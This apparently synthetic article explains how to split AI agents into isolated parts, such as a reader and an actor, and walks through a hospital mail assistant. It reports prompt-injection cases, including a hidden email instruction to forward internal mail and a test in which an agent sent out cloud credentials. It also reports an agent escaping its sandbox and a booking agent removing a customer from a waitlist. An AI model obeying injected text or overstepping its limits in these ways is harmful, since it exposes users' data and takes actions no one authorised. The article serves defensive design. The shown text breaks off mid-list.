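# Isolating the components of AI agents in high-security deployments: containers, separate instances, separate machines and their costs

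## Why the parts of an agent are run apart

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Companies use agents to write and run code, sort email, search the web and operate other software on someone's behalf. Most of this work exposes the agent to text written by strangers, who can include instructions that the model then follows. Organisations that cannot tolerate such a failure divide the agent into parts and run each part in its own container, virtual machine or physical computer, so that an attacker who takes over one part does not gain control of the others. Designers of operating systems, login servers and web browsers developed this technique before language models existed, for programs that outsiders might attack. Agents raise some problems that those programs did not.

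### How an agent works and how prompt injection arises

An agent's model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, does these things. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools into an input, then calls the model. If the output includes a tool request, for example to fetch a web page or run a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Many tools also need credentials, which are passwords, keys or access tokens that prove to another system that a request is authorised.

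A component is any part of such a system that can run apart from the rest. Examples are the harness, a tool, a credential store, a log and a model instance, which is one running use of a model with its own input and tools. Two instances may share the same weights (the numbers that training produces) and nothing else.

Attackers exploit the way the model receives its input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a fetched web page all arrive as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The harness places markers between them, and developers train models to give text from a tool less authority than text from the user. But the markers are also tokens, and the training makes this behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands separately from outside values, so that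 the database never executes a value as a command. Current language models have no equivalent separation.

Untrusted input is any content that an outsider could have written, including web pages, emails, documents and the results of tool calls. In a prompt injection attack, untrusted input contains instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an inbox. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The harness fetches the emails and adds them to the model's input. If the attack works, the model outputs a request to forward the messages, and the harness carries it out with the user's own credentials, so the request looks like any other to the mail server.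 The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. According to Anthropic, any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed to this kind of attack.

### Compromise, blast radius and boundaries

A component is compromised when an attacker controls what it does. Prompt injection can compromise a model instance, and a conventional software flaw can compromise a harness or a tool. The blast radius of a compromised component is everything it can read, change or send, directly or through other components. For example, a model instance without a mail tool still has outgoing mail in its blast radius if it can get another instance to send a message.

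A boundary is an enforced limit between components with different levels of trust. The operating system provides most of the boundaries in agent systems. A process is a running program with its own area of memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system; it controls the hardware and grants or refuses each process's requests for files and network connections. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, network and other processes but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself give an attacker control of the host.

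A boundary of this kind holds no matter what text the model produces, whereas an instruction in the model's input may not. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) uses credentials as an example. If a key never enters the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent works, nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt is caused by an attacker, a careless user or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task that a user had legitimately set.

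### Two factors of risk

Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that a failure could do. In its simplest form the expected loss from one hostile message is

expected loss = p × D,

where p is the probability that the message compromises the agent and D is the cost of the resulting damage. Better training and better filters lower p. Isolation mainly lowers D. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one hostile email in a thousand succeeds against an agent with access to a mailbox of 50,000 messages. If the instance that summarises each email can reach only that email, and can send nothing out, a success exposes one message instead of 50,000, although p has not moved. Isolation can also lower p for some components, because an instance that never receives untrusted input offers an attacker little to work with. This is the reason for dividing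 an agent into a reader, which processes the raw text without powerful tools, and an actor, which holds the tools and does not see the raw text.

Anthropic reports that safeguards and training have steadily made failure less likely, while the potential damage has grown with the models' capabilities and access. A year before that report, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by 2026 it routinely granted such access. More reliable models tend to be given more powerful tools, so total risk may not fall even when failure becomes less likely.

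### What model-level defences achieve

The most recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The tracker opened to the public in December 2026, and Gray Swan keeps its tests private so that they do not end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, and that Anthropic's models did slightly worse. The figure for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, was 94.3%. Open-weight models generally did worse, which is a problem for high-security deployments because an organisation that will not send its data to an outside provider often has to run an open-weight model on its own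 machines.

Rates of a few per cent are a large improvement. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models most resistant to prompt injection. Even so, a strong attack from Gray Swan's test set broke through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's article *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the attack based on earlier results.

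Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The measured rate for Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts is lower than the formula predicts, probably because every attempt fails in some test scenarios, while in a few others an early attempt succeeds. The measured rate is still at least fifty times the single-attempt rate. Sending another email takes an attacker almost no money or effort, although repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody notices.

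Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also make a model look more secure than it is. Anthropic reports that on one such set, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with up to 15. It also reports a much harder test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. Adding probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them reduced the rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

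These high rates need careful interpretation because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which few real attackers could do. Without probes, every successful attack came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which a safety filter had passed about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That may reassure a buyer, but only if the deployment never falls back on another model. If it does, the relevant figure is the weaker model's robustness.

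Browser agents give the most favourable results. With all of Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, compared with 2.64% of attempts without them. However, testers had first developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who works directly against the full set of safeguards. Claude Opus 5 achieved a similar zero in July 2026, which The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A low rate only measures resistance to the attacks known at the time. The same article put the attack success rate against Opus 5 at 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test, but by September Anthropic was reporting 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, after the test had gained more scenarios and attacks.

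Other developers' results support the same conclusion. TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when typed in directly and 3.77% of the time when hidden in material that the agent processes. Both figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved, according to The Decoder.

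### Why human approval does not close the gap

A person could also approve each action, but an attack may be hidden from that person. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that counted an attack as successful only if the agent both performed the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Gray Swan, which ran the contest, received more than 272,000 attempts from 464 participants against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

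The other difficulty is that users can pay less attention to each permission prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic observed this with Claude Code, its programming agent, which originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, though this alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

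Anthropic's first response was to isolate the agent. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries, one around the files Claude Code can reach and one around its network access. Inside them the agent could work largely without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic later added an automatic mode in which a classifier, a model trained to sort acceptable commands from risky ones, handles approvals. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that overstep the agent's task, so Anthropic treats it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

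In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee did not catch this, and Claude followed the instructions in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing transfer.

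### From least privilege to agents

The principle behind such limits is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires, because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple so that people can inspect them.

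OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer, became the best-known application of both ideas. A login server needs full rights over the machine because it must start sessions for any user. In earlier versions, the code that handled data from unknown callers also had those rights, so one mistake in it could give an attacker control of the whole computer. Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server in two. An unprivileged process handles network traffic. For tasks that require more rights, such as checking a password, it sends a request to a small privileged process called the monitor, which accepts only a short list of requests and only at the proper stage of the login. About two thirds of the code could then run without special rights. This technique, called privilege separation, splits a program so that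 the part exposed to attackers has few rights.

Browser developers did the same on a larger scale. Google's Chrome displayed pages in restricted processes from its launch in 2008, but pages from different sites could still share a process, so a malicious page that took over its process might reach a banking session running there. *Site Isolation* (Charles Reis, Alexander Moshchuk and Nasko Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome came to give each site its own process. The designers assumed that attackers would sometimes take over a page's process, so they limited each process to one site's data.

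Agents fit this pattern in most respects. They read files, open network connections and start processes, and the established boundaries work on them as on any other software. One difference is that prompt injection can compromise an agent without any error in the code, because the model is designed to follow instructions in text. An attacker of OpenSSH needed a programming error, which the maintainers could fix once they knew of it. Prompt injection may also leave little trace. Anthropic points out that after an injected instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

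The greater difference is in the messages the parts exchange. The OpenSSH monitor can check every request against its list because the requests are few and have a fixed form. The parts of an agent often communicate in natural language. If a reader reports that a supplier has changed its bank account and wants the next invoice paid to the new one, a program can check the message's length and format, but it cannot tell whether the message is an accurate summary or the attack itself. Restricting the reader to structured facts, such as a date or an amount, limits what an attacker can send through it. Anthropic sees value in this but warns that attackers gain a new opening when the main agent trusts a subordinate instance's output more than raw tool results because it came from inside the system.

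## Deciding which components to separate

A designer can decide where an agent system needs boundaries by tracing what an attacker could reach from each part of it. The work has four steps:

1. List the components, the assets and the channels. An asset is anything an attacker would want to read, change or use, including data, credentials and powers such as sending mail. A channel is any route by which the output of one component reaches another.
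2. Mark every component that receives untrusted input as exposed.
3. Work out the blast radius of each exposed component by following every channel onward.
4. Wherever an exposed component can reach a valuable asset, put a boundary on the route or take the access away.

### Finding the assets and channels

The list has to describe the system as it actually runs. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, and reports problems that a diagram of the intended design would probably not have shown. One agent had 12 access keys in a file that its command shell loaded at start-up, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. Another kept all its credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read. The agents also ran different software versions, and some lacked protections that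 others had.

Channels that run through stored data are easy to overlook. Ross McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, sorts injections by how far they spread. Some affect only the current session, but if the agent writes the injected text to its long-term memory, every later session loads it. The text can also reach other agents through a message or a shared database. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks, warns that a compromise can cross a network of agents in a few hops if nothing authenticates their messages. Logs can also carry injected text to a model that later summarises them.

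### Computing the blast radius

*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) describes a common way to measure reach, which is to draw a graph of permissions and count every resource that a given user or program can access in it. For an agent system, the graph also needs to include the channels between components, because a component's blast radius includes the resources it can reach through other components.

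Let A(x) be the assets that component x can use directly, and let R(c) be the set that contains c and every component to which a compromise of c could spread. The blast radius of c is then

B(c) = the union of A(x) over all x in R(c).

A designer can find R(c) by starting with c, adding every component that receives output from a member of the set, and repeating until the set stops growing. This method pessimistically assumes that a compromise spreads through every channel. The designer can leave a channel out only if ordinary software restricts it so tightly that an attacker could not use it to steer the receiving component. A channel that carries a single date would qualify, unlike one that carries a written summary, although a false date can still do damage.

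### A hospital assistant

A hospital with 200,000 patient records might use an agent to answer email from patients. The agent reads each message and its attachments, looks up the patient's record and sends a reply, for example to explain how to prepare for an appointment. In the simplest design, one model instance does all of this. Its harness runs on a server inside the hospital's network, opens attachments there, and keeps the database password, the mailbox token and the log on the same disk.

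Anyone can write to the hospital, so the agent is exposed. It is also the only component, so its blast radius is everything the server can access. One malicious message could make it search the patient database, mail the results to the attacker and delete the log entries.

A more careful design has five components:

- The credential proxy is an ordinary program without a model. It holds the password and the token. When a message arrives, it looks up the sender's address and opens a case for the patient with that address. Mail from unknown addresses goes to a member of staff.
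- The reader is a model instance that receives the text of the message and reduces it to a few fields, such as the type of request and a date.
- The code runner opens attachments, runs whatever code the conversion needs and returns text to the reader.
- The actor is another model instance. It receives the fields, asks the proxy for the patient's record and writes the reply.
- The log accepts entries from the proxy and from nothing else.

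For each case, the proxy gives the actor one record and lets it send one reply, which goes to the address in that record. The table lists what each component can use directly.

| Asset | Single agent | Reader | Code runner | Actor | Credential proxy | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Whole mailbox | Current message | Current attachments | None | Whole mailbox | None |
| Patient records | All 200,000 | None | None | Current patient's | All 200,000 | None |
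| Outgoing mail | Any recipient | None | None | One reply, to the address on record | Any recipient | None |
| Database and mail credentials | All | None | None | None | All | None |
| Outside connections | Hospital network and internet | Model service | None | Model service | Mail server and database | None |
| Log entries | Read, change, delete | None | None | None | Add | Store |

The calculation includes indirect as well as direct access. A compromised reader might insert an instruction into one of the fields it sends to the actor, so R(reader) contains both instances. The blast radius is therefore the current message, one patient's record and one reply to that patient. The code runner has the same blast radius because it sends its text to the reader.

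The proxy stays outside the set because it accepts only a short list of fixed requests, like the monitor in OpenSSH. A programming error in the proxy would defeat this restriction and expose nearly everything, which is a good reason to keep the proxy small.

The next table compares what one hostile message could reach in the worst case. It includes an intermediate design that splits the model into a reader and an actor but lets the actor fetch any record and write to anyone.

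| Design | Records within reach | Possible recipients | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 200,000 | Anyone | Yes |
| Reader and unrestricted actor | 200,000 | Anyone | No |
| Reader and actor limited to one case | 1 | The address on that record | No |

The intermediate design, which splits the model without narrowing the actor's rights, makes an attack harder because the injected instruction has to make it through the reader's summary and then work on the actor. If the attack succeeds, the attacker still gets every record. Most of the reduction in damage comes from narrowing the actor's rights.

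Separating the code runner from the reader helps against a different kind of attack, though it does not change the number of records. A malicious PDF could exploit a flaw in the conversion software and run the attacker's code. Inside the reader's container, that code could use the connection to the model service, which the code runner does not have, perhaps to send data out.

Even with the split, an attacker could cause patients to receive harmful instructions. Senders' addresses are easy to forge, so an attacker can pose as a patient. The reply goes to the real patient, so the attacker learns nothing from it, but a compromised actor could tell that patient, in the hospital's name, to stop taking a medicine. To rule this out, the hospital would need fixed reply templates or staff approval. It would also need a limit on cases per hour to stop an attacker from repeating the attack across thousands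 of patients.

Hostile instructions can also reach the actor without passing through the reader, because patient records often contain text that patients wrote themselves, for example on admission forms. Both instances must start afresh for each case. If either kept its memory, one patient's message could influence what the assistant does with the next patient's record.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

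A simpler test helps identify the systems that most need this analysis. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data outside the system. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the private data, and removing any one of them blocks the theft.

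Willison points out that external communication includes any web request, even one that loads an image, and links that the agent shows to a user, because these can all carry stolen information. A single tool may also supply all three capabilities. GitHub's connector for AI agents could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and could create pull requests that made the private code visible to outsiders.

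Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three in the same session, Meta says that the agent should not run autonomously and that a person or another reliable check must supervise it.

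The single-agent hospital assistant has all three properties. Meta discusses a similar mail assistant and gives a way to remove each one. Accepting mail only from trusted senders removes [A], but a hospital has to answer its patients. Taking away access to private data removes [B], but the assistant can then answer only general questions. Having a person approve each draft, or allowing only trusted recipients, restricts [C].

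Applying the rule to the whole set R(c) is safer than applying it to one instance at a time. The split design assigns [A] to the reader and [B] and [C] to the actor, so each instance appears to pass on its own, but if the reader can send free text, the actor also processes the attacker's words. Applying the rule to the whole set also fits Meta's advice to stop an attack from completing the path from [A] through [B] to [C]. By this stricter reading, the hospital's actor has all three properties, and its safety against theft depends on the proxy restricting [C] to the patient's own address.

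The trifecta concerns theft, whereas the Rule of Two also covers agents that an attacker could use to delete or alter something. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed this addition but objected that the rule treats the combination of [A] and [C] as safe. Untrusted input and the power to change things can cause harm without any private data. For example, an assistant with no access to records could still send the false medical advice.

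I would therefore treat a failed test as good evidence that the system needs a boundary, and a passed test as much weaker evidence that it does not.

Meta similarly calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and cautions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

### Official guidance

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, added "Segmentation of AI Agent Components" (AML.M0032) in November 2025. The entry recommends security boundaries around an agent's tools and data sources, using controlled interfaces, containers, sandboxes for running code, and limits on how often the agent can call a tool. Sandboxes should have restricted network access, and operators should rebuild them from a clean image before every run. In the hospital, this would stop a malicious attachment from leaving anything in the sandbox that could affect the next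 patient's case.

The entry does not explain how to choose the boundaries, and it concentrates on tools and data sources. A hospital could put its database and code runner behind boundaries and still have one model instance that reads mail from strangers and queries every record. A neighbouring entry, AML.M0033, partly addresses this by recommending that software outside the agent check the inputs and outputs of tools and data sources.

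Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released more detailed joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to segment their systems to limit how far a failure can spread, put high-risk agents in separate domains, and deny agents write access to logs. It also recommends separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", and strict controls on what one agent passes to another. The hospital's reader and actor correspond closely to the "Reader" and "Actuator" roles.

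One of the agencies' invented scenarios shows why they care about segmentation. A company lets an agent sort customer-support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its access rights. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up. Nothing separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them. In terms of the calculation above, the company had never followed the channels out of the scheduling component.

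The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out answering mail from patient records. A hospital that strictly follows this advice would not deploy the assistant, however well it separated the components, and one that deploys it anyway should be able to explain why it accepts the risk.

### Isolation in existing agents

Studies of source code suggest that most existing agents fall well short of this advice. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 17% of the projects it examined ran the agent's actions directly on the host with no isolation. Another 45% used separate processes, which gave only partial separation, and 31% used containers.

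For *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Benjamin Rombaut read the code of 13 open-source programming agents. Three of them, Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode, ran commands in the user's shell without isolation and relied mainly on the user's approval or permission rules. Five ran commands in Docker containers. Codex CLI used the operating system's restrictions on files and network access. The remaining four used other arrangements, such as saving copies of files so that users could undo changes. Rombaut concluded that developers had not settled on a standard for agents that work interactively with a user.

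These figures show where an agent's commands run, but not whether the developers separated the model instance that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. McKerchar writes that no mainstream harness has adopted designs of this kind, and that sandboxing is often available but switched off by default. McKerchar also notes that a sandbox does not prevent misuse of the tools and credentials the agent needs for its work.

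In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and three similar agents. They played the role of either someone allowed to send the agent messages or someone who had written a malicious extension. They ran each agent in a virtual machine, reset it before every test, and watched the operating system to see whether the attack reached its goal within three attempts.

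OpenClaw was vulnerable to all 16 attacks, and IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, was vulnerable to seven. On all four agents, one user could extract another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to outsiders. None of the four isolated its tasks from each other. The output of every tool went into the same model input, where it could influence the next tool call.

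NemoClaw runs the whole of OpenClaw inside a container. The container blocked four of the five attacks on the host and the agent's protected settings, but it did not stop one user from stealing another's data, because both users' sessions were inside it. Similarly, a hospital that put its single agent in a container would protect the server but leave patient records within the agent's reach.

The tests mostly used recommended default settings, so a careful administrator might do better. The choice of model made little difference. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with two other models, most still worked, but with GPT-5.5 the theft of another user's data did not succeed within the test's budget.

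Maiti's healthcare deployment went further than most, with a target design that gives each agent a sandbox, a credential proxy and a list of permitted network destinations. The design relies on labels in the model's input to defend against hostile text. These labels mark outside content as untrusted, but a model may ignore them. The reported results mainly concern misplaced credentials that an automated audit found and the company fixed, so they provide little evidence of how well the design would withstand a determined attacker.

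Designers also have little evidence on which measures work best. Mohammadreza Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers had almost never compared isolation with access control on a shared benchmark. One of the reviewed studies examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and could bypass between 69.0% and 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. The hospital's proxy avoids this weakness because it lists what the actor may do and refuses everything else.

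### When separation is not worth having

A boundary is worth having only if it reduces what an attacker can reach through an exposed component or makes that component harder to compromise. Suppose the hospital split its actor into one instance that fetches the record and another that writes the reply. If the first passed the entire record to the second, the hospital would have another component to pay for and maintain, but an attacker could reach as much as before.

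Some agents have access to little that is worth stealing. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox without the user's logins or private files, though an attacker could still distort its findings. Other systems give the model little power to act. Agentless, one of the programs in Rombaut's study, has a model write proposed code changes as text, which a fixed program then processes. The model cannot run commands, so there is less to isolate.

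An agent that receives no untrusted input also has less need to be split, but this condition is harder to meet than it sounds. An assistant that answers staff questions from the hospital's own treatment guidelines would meet it, but not if it could also search patient records, which contain text written by patients. In Meta's example of an internal programming agent, developers have to filter every data source by author before the agent may read it.

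Even without an attacker, an agent may do things that its user did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant whose user had asked only for a gym booking. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Separating the component that reads text from the one that takes actions would not have helped, because no hostile text was involved. The booking system should have refused both changes, whoever requested them.

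Some tasks are better done without an agent. The six agencies advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. If most of the hospital's mail is from patients asking when their appointment is, a web page behind the patient login could show them the time without using a model, and the assistant would need access to far fewer records.

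## Giving untrusted input its own model instance

Running the hospital's original single agent in a container would not stop prompt injection, even if the container allowed connections only to the patient database and the mail server. The agent needs both for its ordinary work, so a hostile email could make it fetch another patient's record and send it to the attacker without escaping the container.

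Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone with fewer rights tricks it into misusing its legitimate rights. A stronger container would not prevent this, so the hospital's more careful design has a separate model instance read text from strangers.

### How the reader and the actor work together

Willison (2023) proposed the split into a reader and an actor in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, calling them the quarantined and privileged models. The reader has no tools, because Willison assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes messages between the two models and carries out the actor's tool calls.

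If a member of the hospital's staff asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes as follows:

1. The controller passes the request to the actor, which has not seen the email.
2. The actor asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
3. The controller does so and tells the actor only that VAR1 is ready.
4. The actor asks for a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email and sends it to the reader.
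6. The reader writes a summary, which the controller stores as VAR2.
7. The actor asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The actor selects every step but receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2. A hostile instruction in the email can corrupt the summary but can't make the assistant forward the mailbox, because the reader has no mail tool and the actor never receives the instruction.

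Willison allows one exception to the rule that the actor must not see the reader's output. If the reader only has to sort a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the actor. The actor must not see any other output, even after several models have processed it, because a hostile prompt can make a model repeat the injection in its answer.

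The same approach works for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the actor sees the screen with the untrusted regions masked, and a reader answers questions about those regions. The system refuses keyboard input while the selected part of the screen is masked, so the actor cannot copy hidden text or type into it. When a rule blocks a tool call, the actor receives a fixed explanation that never quotes the content.

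Each of these rules closes a small route by which untrusted text could reach the actor, and a designer can easily miss one. Willison worried about this from the start, because a single programming mistake that leaks text to the actor would waste the whole effort. He called the proposal "pretty bad" for its complexity and its effect on users.

Some companies have built such systems anyway. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes agents that approve or deny requests for access to a customer's computer systems. Quarantined agents read users' reasons for their requests and usually turn them into a choice from a fixed list. These agents have no approval tool, so no wording can make them approve a request. The privileged agents never see the original wording, although they sometimes receive a summary of it. ConductorOne gives no results from attacks on the system.

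### Separate contexts and separate processes

Two model instances have separate contexts when the harness keeps a separate input for each and does not copy text freely between them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents, describes the dual-LLM pattern as a set of separate conversations. One harness process can hold all the conversations and send them to the same model service. If the software around each instance runs in its own process, the operating system keeps that software separate too.

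Separate contexts keep an injected instruction out of the actor's input, provided the harness has no errors. They do not help if an attacker exploits a flaw in the harness, for example in the code that decodes emails, because the attacker's program would then run in the process that also holds the actor's conversation and its connections to tools. Separate processes can contain that attack, but they do not prevent prompt injection if a program copies the reader's text into the actor's input.

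The hospital therefore needs both. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends sandboxing every agent's actions as far as possible, whichever pattern its designers choose for the models.

Extracting facts from a text is usually easier than planning a task, so the reader can be a smaller model than the actor. An organisation could run the reader on its own machines and use an outside provider only for the actor. The provider would then not receive the raw documents.

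### What the reader may send back

An attacker influences the actor mainly through the reader's answer, so the form of that answer matters a great deal. Suppose an attacker poses as a patient and sends the hospital this email: "I am having a colonoscopy on 14 March. Can I eat breakfast that day?" Below the question, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to tell the patient to stop taking her heart medicine. Suppose also that the reader is fooled, and the attacker now controls what it sends.

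A message that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits of information. If the reader may send a 500-character summary using the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, the summary can carry up to 500 × log₂ 95, or about 3,285 bits. Ordinary prose uses only a small part of that capacity, but 500 characters are enough for an instruction. If the reader may only choose one of eight request types and one of the next 365 days, there are 8 × 365 = 2,920 possible messages, so each carries at most about 11.5 bits.

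| Form of the answer | What the actor should receive | Most bits the actor can read | What a compromised reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, up to 500 characters | "The patient asks whether she may eat before a colonoscopy on 14 March." | 3,285 | Write an instruction |
| Structured fields, including a text field of up to 200 characters | Type: preparation. Date: 14 March. Details: "asks about breakfast" | 1,325 | Write a shorter instruction |
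| Restricted types only | Type: preparation. Date: 14 March | 11.5 | Choose the wrong type or date |
| Reference | VAR1 | 0 | Change the text that VAR1 stands for |

Because only 2,920 messages are possible, the hospital could run the actor on each one against a few test records and inspect the replies before the assistant goes into use, which it could never do with free text.

The second row shows why structured output may protect less than it appears to. Developers often ask a model for JSON, a notation for labelled fields, because a program can easily check that every field is present, but an attacker can still write an instruction in any field that accepts text.

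Numbers need limits too, because a sufficiently large integer can encode any text, and so can a long list of small ones. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, cap the length of lists to rule this out. The actor would have to decode the hidden text and obey it, which seems unlikely, but the cap has little downside.

The actor learns nothing from a reference as long as the controller chooses its name and always confirms in the same words. However, the text behind the reference still reaches wherever the actor sends it. If the actor forwards VAR1 to a nurse, the nurse reads what the attacker wrote, and Willison warns that such text can trick a person into doing something the model could not do.

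### False values that pass every check

Restricting a value's form does not make it true. In the example, a compromised reader could report the date as 15 March. The actor would then tell the patient to start fasting a day late, and the hospital might have to postpone the examination. Software can catch this error by comparing the date with the appointment in the patient's record, but when a patient asks for a new appointment, there is no recorded date to compare. Even a one-bit value can do harm if it indicates whether the patient wants to cancel.

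References have the same weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in the dual-LLM pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader extracts the address, but an instruction hidden in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead. The actor passes on the reference, and the controller sends the document to the attacker. The attack works even though the address is well formed and the actor has read nothing hostile. DeepMind's system, CaMeL, records where each value came from, so a rule can block email to an address that came from an untrusted source or require the user's approval first.

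A reader can also leak any private data it receives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that has its reader draft a reply from Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, then sends the draft to the attacker. An instruction in the email can make the reader copy the notes into the draft. The attacker then receives the notes, even though the agent makes only the tool calls it planned. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a draft can carry data in invisible characters, so a person who checks it may see nothing wrong. The hospital avoids this problem by giving the reader only the current message and having the actor write the reply.

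Using a new reader for each item limits the damage from false values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. The agent starts one reader per file, and each reader reports only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can still get sent to the accountants, but it cannot affect how the agent treats any other file.

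### What happens when the two designs meet real attacks

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured the effects of splitting the agent and of structuring its output separately. They began with 22,899 different emails from a public contest organised by Microsoft, all of which had made an older assistant send an unauthorised message. Only 649 of them, or 2.83%, worked against a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. Cheng and Tsao then tried these 649 against three other designs:

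- A single agent with structured output still fell to 92 attacks, or 14.18%.
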